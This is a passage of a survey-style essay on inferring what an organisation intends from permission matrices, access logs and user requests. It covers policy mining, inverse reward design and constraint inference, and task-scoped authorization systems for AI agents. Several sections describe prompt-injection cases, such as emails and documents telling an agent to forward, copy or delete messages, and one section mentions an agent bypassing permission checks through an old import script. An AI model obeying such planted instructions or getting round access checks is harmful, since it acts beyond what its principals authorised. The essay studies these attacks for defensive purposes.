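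In the accounts office example, each attribute value and operation in a rule adds one to its size. "Everyone may read invoices" covers six grants with a size of two, so it scores 3. "Clerks may create payments" covers four grants with a size of three and scores 1.33, while "approvers may approve payments" scores 0.67. If the personnel data list only job titles, the two approval grants need separate rules naming Cai and Fay, each of which covers one grant and scores 0.33.

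This is an improvement on role mining because Cai's p3 now stands out. Xu and Stoller designed their error detection for such cases, noting that wrongly granted permissions often remain after people change jobs. Their algorithm reports grants that only low-scoring rules cover. But the rules for Cai and Fay have the same score, so any threshold that flags one grant flags both, and a threshold of 0.67 or more would also reject the approvers' rule, only because the office has so few approvers. If the personnel data listed supplier records among Fay's duties, a rule could cover p4 without naming Fay, but again somebody would have to have recorded the reason.

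The rule that everyone may read invoices is accurate today because all six employees work in accounts, but it would also let a newly hired driver read them. Xu and Stoller acknowledge that dropping conditions can give new users inappropriate access, and they let administrators mark attributes that the algorithm must keep.

They tested the miner on policies they had written for a university, a hospital and a project office, because they knew of no suitable public data from real organisations. It recovered all three with small differences, and with none when they told it to keep the type of resource. They then added errors equal to up to 12% of the grants. They scored detection by dividing the number of errors the miner correctly reported by that number plus the errors it missed and the false alarms it raised. The score was at least 0.94 for permissions people should not have had, and at least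 0.63 for permissions they should have had but lacked.

Those scores come from favourable conditions. To imitate an experienced administrator, Xu and Stoller chose the thresholds that best matched the errors they had planted. More importantly, every grant that broke the pattern in their policies was a planted error rather than a deliberate exception, so the test could not show what happens to someone like Fay.

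### Learning from what people did

Sometimes no list of permissions exists, perhaps because the rules are buried in a program. Xu and Stoller (2018), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, adapted their algorithm to work from records of what people did. A log shows only the permissions that people used, so the miner has to allow some actions that never appear in it. The difficulty is deciding how many. Their score for a rule becomes:

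(newly covered log permissions ÷ size of rule) × (1 − w × share of the rule's permissions absent from the log)

The weight w is larger when the log is more complete. With their settings, if a tenth of a rule's permissions are missing from the log, the rule loses 35% of its score when the log is complete, but only 15% when the log covers 60% of what people may do. Someone has to estimate that coverage, although a rough guess seems to be enough. When the true coverage was 80%, guesses between 70% and 90% changed the similarity between the mined and original policies by at most 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1.

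In a small example, a log has three entries: a lecturer adds a score to a course's gradebook, the lecturer reads a score, and a student who is the course's teaching assistant adds a score. The original rule lets anyone who teaches a course add and read its scores. Xu and Stoller's algorithm recovers that rule exactly. Letting the assistant read scores is a guess, because the log contains no such event. The guess is right here, but a university that wanted assistants to enter scores without reading anyone else's could have produced the same three entries, and the algorithm would have returned the same rule.

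In tests with artificial logs that covered 60% of permissions, the mined policies had an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals, while a policy that allowed only the logged actions would have scored 0.6. At most 3% of the permissions in the mined policies were absent from the originals.

*An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues, 2020) lists Xu and Stoller's work among the methods that can't produce a good policy from an incomplete log. The two groups disagree partly about how incomplete logs are. Xu and Stoller regard anything below 90% coverage as a severe test, whereas Karimi and colleagues expect that a real log may contain only a small fraction of possible requests. Coverage of 90% is plausible for a payment system that six people use every day, but much less so for a document store where most people never open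 most files.

Karimi and colleagues also use refused requests. Their method groups similar log entries and builds a rule from the attribute values that are unusually common or rare in each group. It then compares the resulting policy with the log, loosening rules that refuse what the old system allowed and tightening rules that allow what it refused. This could settle the gradebook example if the assistant had once tried to read a score and been refused. But a refusal is evidence of what the old system did, and if that system was misconfigured, a policy that matched the log perfectly would preserve the error.

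For the accounts office, a log might distinguish the forgotten permission from the deliberate one, which the matrix does not. If Cai stopped approving payments after changing jobs, a recent log would contain no approvals by Cai but would show Fay's changes to bank details. The method would fail if Cai kept approving payments out of habit. It could also fail if Fay changed bank details only twice a year, because Xu and Stoller treat rarely used permissions as likely errors when they suspect noise. Organisations often want someone to hold a permission that they hope nobody will need, such as emergency access to a patient's record.

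### Putting the mined policy into words

A mined policy is easier to trust if the people whose intentions it supposedly captures can read it. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, a tool built to make mined policies readable. Kumar and colleagues describe how permissions drift from official policy over the years until the audit logs reflect the policy actually in use. LANTERN mines rules from those logs with an improved version of Xu and Stoller's algorithm. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then explains the rules in plain English so that managers can compare them with what they intended and correct them.

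This is a more modest use of mining, since the manager makes the final judgement. It also avoids relying on a language model to find the rules by itself. When Kumar and colleagues tried that, the results got worse once a log had more than about 500 entries, although newer models may handle longer logs.

On artificial logs generated from attribute-based rules, the rules LANTERN mined covered every logged permission once LANTERN had about 600 to 800 log entries. On logs from a simulated organisation where each file had its own access list, coverage levelled off at 80% to 89%. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a success because the remaining permissions were discretionary and followed no pattern. That is reasonable if the aim is a compact set of rules, but less so if the aim is to find out what people want, because the remaining permissions may include some of the most deliberate choices in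 the organisation, like Fay's p4.

The summaries were accurate, with average scores between 90% and 99.8% on policies of 3 to 29 rules, as judged by another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked whether the text captured each rule. This check did not cover the policy's purpose and business logic, which matter for intent. The prompt instructs Gemini to open with the purpose and explain the business logic, but the mined rules contain neither. Given rules that let clerks create payments and approvers approve them, a model could easily add that the company separates these duties to prevent fraud. It might be right, but managers could accept a sensible explanation for a pattern that nobody had planned.

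### Learning rules from an agent's own behaviour

All these methods learn from the permissions people hold or the actions they take. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents by learning rules from an agent's own activity. Its system records an agent during a trial period called staging, when users give it ordinary, valid tasks. The system then restricts the agent to behaviour that resembles what it recorded.

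The rules cover the order of the agent's tool calls and the details of each call. For the order, AgentGuardian draws a graph of the agent's tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. For the details, it converts each tool call into a list of 150 numbers that represent its inputs and circumstances, and groups similar calls. It gives each group a rule with limits on quantities such as processing time, and text patterns for inputs such as file names. A language model merges overlapping patterns. AgentGuardian then allows a new tool call only if the agent's path is in the graph and the call satisfies at least one group's rule.

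One published rule, for an agent that reads files, shows how loosely such rules can match what people want. It allows reading only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33. Abaev and colleagues describe this as normal working hours, but nobody would choose those exact times, which are the earliest and latest in the records. They also say the rule limits the agent to text files in two folders, with further restrictions in one of them. But the pattern as printed includes a third alternative that matches any path without spaces, so it would also accept text files from other folders. Because the rules are readable, a reviewer could catch both problems, but only if they already knew the intended limits.

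Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications, a research assistant that summarises files and web pages and an IT support agent. For each they created 100 legitimate tasks, using 60 to learn the rules and 40 to test them, and added 10 improper ones. The improper tasks ranged from malformed email addresses to IT complaints with a hidden command to list every user on the network.

AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 improper tasks, including all 10 for the research assistant. It wrongly blocked 8 of the 80 legitimate ones. Four of these had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four followed legitimate paths that had not come up in staging. In another 6 legitimate tasks, the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, made a mistake such as inventing a file name. AgentGuardian flagged all six, so it caught ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. The detection rate is a rough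 estimate because there were only 20 improper tasks.

The learned rules depended heavily on the amount of training data. With 10 examples, the pattern for one file-writing tool accepted almost any text, while 60 examples produced a much stricter one. More data can't solve every problem, though. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that rare but valid requests will fall outside the learned rules, and that text patterns can't reliably separate harmless instructions from malicious ones.

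The method also assumes that nothing misleading happens during staging. Abaev and colleagues suggest removing rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but a mistake that the agent makes every day would not be rare. In their experiment the assumption held because they wrote the legitimate tasks themselves. Their choice of tasks therefore reflected the principals' intentions, and AgentGuardian generalised from those examples. Such tasks are better evidence of intent than an old grant, since somebody chose them with this agent in mind, but that person must already know what the agent should do.

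Suppose the office ran Cai's agent in staging, and the agent approved its own payments every day because p3 allowed it. Unless someone noticed, AgentGuardian would learn that approval normally follows creation. If the agent later tried to message Dee for a signature, which it had never done in staging, AgentGuardian would block the message.

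## Treating a grant as evidence about preferences

Policy mining finds patterns across many grants, but an analyst can also take a single grant and ask what the person who made it probably wanted. Specification learning, a family of methods that infer goals or constraints from what people do, choose or leave behind, addresses this kind of question. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a goal that would make it sensible. Most of this research concerns robots, but administrators also have goals when they grant permissions.

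### The administrator's options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one model for many kinds of human behaviour. They treat each behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody ever listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop. People usually choose good options but sometimes choose badly, so the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value:

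P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C]

C is the set of options and c is the one the person chose. The reward r(c) is how much the person values the result of choosing c, averaged over the possible outcomes. β measures how reliably they choose well. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always pick the best option. An observer with a prior belief about r can update it after each choice using Bayes' rule.

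Jeon and colleagues wrote about robots, not access control, so applying the formula to an administrator is an extension of their work. The options become the policies the administrator could have set, and the outcomes are what people then do with their permissions. Administrators also have costs of their own. Refining a permission takes time, and refusing one that somebody needs blocks work and brings complaints. The value of a policy g to the administrator is therefore roughly:

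value(g) = benefit of wanted actions − harm from unwanted actions − effort of refining g − cost of the work g blocks

Suppose an administrator can either leave p3 with Cai or remove it. With two options, the formula reduces to P(grant) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the value of granting minus the value of refusing. If β is 1, a d of about 2.9 gives a probability of 0.95. If the office doesn't want Cai to approve payments, but the expected harm only equals the trouble of removing p3, then d is zero and the administrator is as likely to leave it as to remove it. An analyst who ignored the expected harm and the trouble of removal would treat a permission left in place for convenience as evidence that the office wants Cai to approve payments.

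The analyst also has to know which options the person had. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well, and even their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have made any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates their options can at worst become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them can at worst learn nothing. They recommend erring towards assuming too few options.

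An administrator's controls can be just as clumsy. If the payment system offered only "basic" access, which includes only p1, and "full" access, which includes all four permissions, anyone who wanted Ana to create payments would have to give her full access. An analyst who thought the permissions could be granted separately would conclude that the office wanted Ana to edit bank details. Permissions have an advantage over joysticks because the software's settings page lists the options, but it doesn't show which ones the administrator knew about.

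### Putting numbers on a grant

Let W mean that the principals want holders of a role to perform a particular action. The figures here are invented to show how the reasoning works. Before looking at the matrix, the analyst gives W a probability of 0.2, since most roles need only a few of the things a system can do. If the principals want the action, the role has the permission 95% of the time. If they don't, it still has the permission half the time, because nobody has taken the trouble to remove it. Bayes' rule then gives:

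P(W | grant) = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.19 ÷ 0.59 = 0.32

Even with a grant, the action is still more likely to be unwanted than wanted. A missing grant is much stronger evidence, and lowers the probability that the action is wanted from 0.2 to 0.02.

If a stricter office left unwanted permissions in place only 5% of the time, the same grant would raise W to 0.83. The value of a grant as evidence therefore depends mostly on how often administrators grant permissions nobody wants, a fact about organisations that can't be derived from the formula.

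Usage adds information. Suppose that, over 90 days, people use a wanted permission with probability 0.6 and an unwanted one with probability 0.05.

| What the analyst knows | P(W) if 50% of unwanted actions are granted | P(W) if 5% are granted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No grant | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Grant | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Grant, used in 90 days | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Grant, unused in 90 days | 0.17 | 0.67 |

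In the lax office, a log entry is stronger evidence than the grant itself that the principals want the action. But the result depends on the usage figures. If Cai went on approving payments out of habit, so that people used unwanted permissions half the time, the probability that the principals want the action would be only 0.36 for a used grant. If the permission is for emergencies, and people need it in only 1% of 90-day periods, leaving it unused is almost no evidence either way, and the probability stays at about 0.33.

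The analyst must also avoid counting one decision several times. Jeon and colleagues combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid only if the pieces are independent once the reward is known. In the lax office, ten independent grants of the same permission to ten clerks would raise W from 0.2 to 0.99. If an administrator set up one clerk and copied the account nine times, the ten grants reflect a single choice, and W should rise only to 0.32.

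### Why a refusal can mean more than a grant

In the lax office, a grant multiplies the odds of W by 1.9, while a missing grant divides them by ten. A missing grant is more informative there because administrators wrongly grant access far more often than they wrongly withhold it. In the strict office, the two errors are equally rare, so a grant multiplies the odds by 19 and a missing grant divides them by 19. In general, a missing grant shifts the odds more than a grant does when P(grant | not W) is closer to one half than P(grant | W) is.

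This matters to an agent when it can get around the system's permission checks, for example with the office's old import script. Otherwise, the system will block whatever the agent's account lacks permission to do. If the blank under p4 in Cai's row implies a probability of 0.02 that the office wants clerks to edit bank details, the agent has good reason not to use the script, whether or not it is permitted to.

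The calculation assumes that somebody considered every cell, but some cells are blank only by default. Suppose administrators in the lax office considered only half the cells and left the rest empty. A grant would still raise W to 0.32, because every grant comes from a cell that somebody considered. But a blank would lower W only from 0.2 to 0.15. If they had considered one cell in ten, a blank would lower W only to 0.19, and the grant would now be the better evidence.

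It would help to know which blanks in a policy somebody had noticed. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) worked on a similar problem for household robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argued that the condition of a place where people have been living already reflects what those people want. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it.

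Their algorithm considers every past that could have led to the present state s and adds up the probabilities:

P(s | r) = sum of P(past | r) over every past that ends in s

The algorithm then looks for the reward r that makes the present state most probable. In small simulated rooms, it inferred that Alice didn't want the vase broken. It also inferred from two apples in a basket that she wanted apples picked, although the robot had no instructions. It failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would be expected to stay intact there whatever she wanted, so the algorithm gave it almost no importance and the robot walked over it. Two simpler methods, which only tried to avoid changing things or doing anything irreversible, left the vase intact.

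A blank in a permissions table may be deliberate, or it may never have been tested. If clerks often need to correct a supplier's bank details and the system stops them every week, somebody will have complained, and a blank that survives the complaints is probably deliberate. A blank that no clerk has ever run into is weak evidence of what anyone wants. An access log that records refused requests could help to tell the two kinds apart. For blanks with no refused requests, the simpler methods' caution is a better guide than inference, because a change the agent doesn't make can't violate a preference it failed to detect.

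Shah and colleagues had to give their algorithm a complete model of each small room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that model with learned models that work backwards from the present, and reproduced a movement skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. Recent work has mostly stopped simulating the past and instead prompts language models to identify what matters in their surroundings.

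In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements that the agent could discover by exploring. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but implicitly wants to keep active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. That figure depends partly on how the tasks were selected, because they kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. Newer models would probably do better.

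Recognising that information is relevant may be harder for an agent than finding it. According to *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), language-model agents consistently find relevant information they weren't expecting and then ignore it. *AURA* (2026) describes a system designed to counter this kind of literal-mindedness. Before using any tool, it estimates the gap between what the user asked for and what they probably need, and uses the estimate to decide how many things to check. Cai's agent could easily look up who else holds p3, but it would also have to recognise that Cai's unusual combination of permissions matters to a request about a backlog.

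### Situations the author had in mind

A grant can outlast the circumstances in which somebody made it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied this problem for reward functions, the numerical goals that engineers write for robots. They argued that a reward function is only evidence about what its designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

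The experiment takes place on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and writes a reward function that produces this behavior on a training map of dirt and grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that follows the reward function literally may drive through the lava.

Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that designers tend to write goals that work well in the situations they have in mind:

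P(written goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces on the training map)

The training map has no lava, so a goal that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there, and the robot must treat both as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible goals, and it avoided the lava, even when lava appeared only as unfamiliar sensor readings. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

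The accounts office would face a problem like the lava example if a software update let anyone with p2 send payments in foreign currencies. Whoever gave Ana p2 years ago would have done so whether or not the office wanted clerks to send money abroad. The two probabilities in the Bayesian calculation are then equal, so the grant leaves the probability of W at 0.2. The permission can therefore be good evidence about domestic payments without being evidence about foreign ones, even though the matrix has one "yes" for both.

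Planning for the worst can make an agent miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava if the designer had mentioned neither. An agent that declined every unfamiliar action would soon annoy the people it worked for. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this, and *CRED* (2026) addresses which questions to ask. It constructs new environments in which people compare two courses of action, and searches for those where their answers should be most informative. It still models those answers with the exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues use.

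Cai's agent can learn from a question about a case where the possible policies differ. Asking whether Cai may read invoices would teach it nothing. A more useful question is whether a payment that Cai created, due today, can go out while Dee and Eli are both on leave. If the manager says the payment must wait, the office cares more about the second signature than about paying on time.

### Inferring rules from what people avoid

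Logs can also reveal a rule that nobody wrote down, if people keep passing up an obvious shortcut. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the analyst already knows roughly what people are trying to do, such as reach a destination by a short route. Their method predicts how people would behave if nothing were forbidden and looks for a rule that explains the difference. Under a rule C, the probability of any path that C allows is:

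P(path | C) = exp(R(path)) ÷ Z(C)

R(path) is the path's reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that the rule C allows. Forbidding high-reward paths makes Z(C) smaller, which makes the paths people took more probable. A rule that forbids something anyone did has a probability of zero. The best rule therefore forbids as much expected behaviour as possible without forbidding anything people did.

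Scobee and Sastry first recorded people walking across an empty space, to learn their usual preference for short routes. They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. From the routes alone, the method detected an obstacle in the middle of the space, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free squares as blocked. In a simulated grid, it also missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that would have been rare even without the ban because the goal lay to the right.

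The method could show whether the accounts office follows the dynamic form of separation of duty, which the matrix can't show. Suppose the log covers a period when Cai properly did both jobs. Cai created ten payments, and Dee or Eli approved each one. If the three approvers had been equally likely to take each payment, the probability that Cai would approve none of the ten would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. A rule against approving one's own payments would make that outcome certain, and so almost 60 times as likely.

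The analyst still has to think of the rule and include "the approver created the payment" among the candidates that the method considers. Allowing every conceivable rule doesn't help because, as Scobee and Sastry explain, the best-fitting one would then forbid everything that isn't in the log. They avoid this by adding simple rules one at a time and stopping when another would improve the fit too little.

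Scobee and Sastry's method also requires that nobody ever broke the rule. If Cai had approved just one of those ten payments, the method would have given the rule a probability of zero, even if everyone followed it for the rest of the year. People in real offices make exceptions, so an analyst would need a version that tolerates a few violations, which Scobee and Sastry left to future work.

More recent research studies the same basic problem. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) assumes a known reward and looks for the constraint that an expert respects while pursuing it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for choosing which demonstrations to request, because existing methods can need a great many, and tests it on simulated vehicles and a robot arm. Neither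 paper deals with offices, where the reward is also uncertain because, for example, Dee may have approved all ten payments out of a liking for approving payments.

### Careful and careless administrators

These methods all assume something about how people make mistakes. They usually assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but people can also be wrong because they are still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what an observer can infer from someone whose choices improve with experience. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee learning how much better it is than the others.

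An agent may need to know how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If a new administrator experiments with Cai's permissions and settles on leaving p3 in place, that suggests the administrator prefers keeping p3 to removing it, but not whether removing it would be a disaster or a minor nuisance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for people whose errors follow the exponential formula, because the frequency of each error then shows how little the person loses by making it. But their method requires knowing β, the measure of how reliably the person chooses.

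Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered what happens when the observer knows nothing about the person's reliability. They divide a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and lapses. The observer sees only the behaviour, π:

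p(R) = π

Any reward can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions. Someone who wants R and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards. Watching them for longer or in more situations doesn't help distinguish them, because they would do the same thing every time.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal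 proof, that an explanation most people would find reasonable is more complicated than these.

In the accounts office, a "yes" under p3 could come from a careful administrator who wanted Cai to approve payments or a careless one who didn't. The same ambiguity affects the whole table, as the earlier figures show. In the lax office, the principals want 20% of the possible actions, and administrators also grant half of the unwanted ones, so 59% of the cells contain a grant. In another office, the principals might want 60% of the actions and administrators might grant only 5% of the rest, which also puts a grant in 59% of the cells. The probability that a granted action is wanted is 0.32 in the first office and 0.97 in the second, but an analyst can't tell the two offices apart by counting grants.

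To choose between them, the analyst needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions: beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable decision. People rely on these whenever they judge one another, usually without noticing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes inferring rewards as ill-posed, because many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning takes facts about what people do and treats them as standards for what an AI system should do. This objection has some force for Cai's p3, since even a perfect account of why the administrator left it there might show only that the administrator was busy.

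Evidence about how someone made a decision can distinguish between motives that would lead to the same decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour can help show which motive she had.

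An office keeps some records of this kind. A request form might record that Fay needs p4 to maintain the supplier records, and the date on Cai's p3 might show that the grant is older than Cai's present job. If a manager renewed p3 last month after reviewing Cai's account alone, that is good evidence that somebody wanted it, but it is hardly evidence at all if the manager renewed four hundred permissions in two minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that inspecting someone's reasoning works only if the labels mean what they appear to mean. For example, "required for role" on a form may be a considered reason or the default text.

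The analyst can also measure carelessness directly by picking cells at random, both grants and blanks, and asking the responsible managers whether they want each action. The answers give estimates of the probabilities that the matrix leaves open, which the office can apply to the cells nobody asked about. Treating the managers' answers as the truth about what the office wants is a sensible normative assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order. Managers may also be reluctant to admit they forgot a permission existed.

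Finally, the administrator could remove a permission and see who objects. Fay would probably object to losing p4 the next time a supplier changed banks, but Cai might go months without noticing the loss of p3.

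## The view that intent must come from the task

Even an agent that drew perfect inferences from Cai's permissions would learn only what the office wants a clerk to be able to do, not what Cai wants done this morning. People who treat standing permissions as only a limit therefore want the agent to learn from the request what to do within that limit.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, gives a reason to take this idea seriously now. Limiting access task by task has been an ideal since the 1970s, but organisations settled for role-based access because changing an employee's access for every task takes people's time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can choose permissions for it in milliseconds.

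### Authority over effects

Wei and Xiong propose grants that authorise effects for a particular task. An effect consists of an action and a resource, plus recipients and an amount where they apply. Disclosing a summary to Alice is one example. Current systems tend to lose such restrictions. The instruction to send Alice a summary becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail server then checks only that the credential is valid.

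To compare an agent's actions with a grant, Wei and Xiong attach an "effect contract" to each tool call. It lists everything the call could cause, including effects on third parties. If C is the set of effects in the grant and κ(c) is the contract for call c, the central condition is:

κ(c) ⊆ C for every call c in the plan

The system checks the whole plan at the start, then checks each call when the agent makes it, because the agent may revise the plan but can't revise the grant. It refuses any call that has no contract. Its weakness is that somebody has to write the contracts, and if a contract omits an effect, the system will allow that effect without anyone noticing.

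Suppose the grant covers sending the summary to Alice, and a document the agent reads contains an instruction to copy Bob as well. The system refuses to send Bob the summary because the grant doesn't cover that. But if the user had listed both Alice and Bob as acceptable recipients, the document could lead the agent to choose Bob. Wei and Xiong therefore sort what an agent reads by its source. Data may inform the content of the work, evidence may resolve a choice that the grant leaves open, and only authority may change the grant. In the accounts office, an invoice would be data, and a trusted list of disputed invoices could be evidence about which ones to pay. An invoice's text could not extend the task to editing bank details.

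The authority an agent needs depends on its plan, and Zhou and Zhang point out that permission for one way of reaching a goal need not cover another. Cai's agent could clear the backlog by creating payments and leaving them for Dee to approve, which requires p1 and p2. It could also approve the payments itself, which requires p3 as well.

Zhou and Zhang add that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, since it may discover only halfway through a task which file or tool it needs. The grant must therefore leave some room for discovery, which makes it harder to limit the agent to exactly what the task requires.

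### Writing a policy for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca that uses a language model to turn the user's request into limits that a computer can check. Conseca gives the model the request, the documentation for the agent's tools, some example policies, and any context that the developer has decided to trust, such as the date and the user's contacts. It withholds the contents of emails because an attacker could have put instructions in them.

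The model then writes a policy for this one task. For each operation, the policy states whether the agent may use it at all, what its inputs must look like, and why. Ordinary code checks every proposed action against the policy, so instructions in a malicious email can't override the check. If the code refuses an action, it returns the reason and the agent can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The resulting policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it only from Alice, to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line. The ban on deletion is a safe inference, but the subject rule would block a reply to an urgent message titled "Server down". According to the policy's explanation, recipients must be in Alice's list of work addresses, but the pattern accepts any address at work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian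 rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the explanations match the rules.

They tested Conseca on 20 tasks on a simulated computer, all of which required some judgement, such as deciding which files were important. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no restrictions, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that allowed no changes.

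The fixed policy did worse on a different test. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The user wants forwarding in one task and not in another, and a standing permission to forward email can't distinguish the two. The experiment is small, but it is good evidence that some of what people want can be learned from the request and not from the permissions.

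Conseca has difficulty when a request refers to information that the model writing the policy can't see. If Alice tells the agent to do whatever her manager asks in an email, the model has to write the policy without reading the email. "Clear the invoice backlog" is similar, because the right actions depend on the contents of invoices written by outsiders.

### Finding permissions for a plan

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) start from the agent's plan instead. Their system, also called MiniScope, sits between an agent and services such as Gmail. It uses OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account without learning the password. Each OAuth permission, called a scope, allows a set of operations. MiniScope treats one scope as broader than another if it allows everything the other does and more.

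The agent begins with no permissions and submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use. MiniScope then chooses the set of scopes with the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum of cost(v) over every chosen scope v

The chosen scopes must together cover every operation in the plan. MiniScope penalizes each scope by the number of operations it allows, although a developer could use a different measure. It shows the user any scopes the agent doesn't already have, and the user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or always. It then checks every call the agent makes.

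Zhu and colleagues found that this was more reliable than asking a language model to choose. Given the plan and the available scopes, proprietary models such as GPT-5 found the best set of scopes 70% to 83% of the time. MiniScope also identified six commercial connectors that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have covered the actions it offered.

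But the smallest set of permissions for a plan can still allow actions the user doesn't want, if the plan includes them. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope works out which scope allows deletion and asks the user for it, and the user can refuse. If the email had instead led the agent to send its reply to the wrong person, the agent would have needed no new scope and MiniScope would not have alerted the user.

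A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For about 30% to 33% of the tasks built from Microsoft's table, and 3.2% of those built from Google's groups of related operations, at least two minimal sets of permissions were sufficient and neither contained the other. For example, to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent could hold either a scope that covers 286 operations and lets it change data, or a read-only scope that covers 565 operations across more services.

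MiniScope's cost measure would favour the first because it covers fewer operations. An organisation more worried about damage than disclosure would reasonably prefer the second. The percentages show that the choice can depend on the organisation's priorities even when both the task and the plan are known. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often real users would face this choice.

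### Matching requests to scopes

The server that issues an agent's credentials normally receives the scopes the agent requests, but not the task the user gave the agent. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) proposes a trusted intermediary that also sends the server the user's original request. The server then uses a language model to check whether each scope's tool suits the task, and grants only the scopes that pass.

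To test this, they built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public collections of tools. They picked one to three tools at a time and had GPT-4o write realistic tasks that required those tools without asking for them directly. They then mixed in requests for the wrong tools, mostly from the same collection as the right ones. For comparison, they used tasks from Toucan, an existing dataset whose tasks often read like lists of steps. GPT-4o also did the matching.

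| Tools the task needs | ASTRA precision | ASTRA recall | Toucan precision | Toucan recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Two | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

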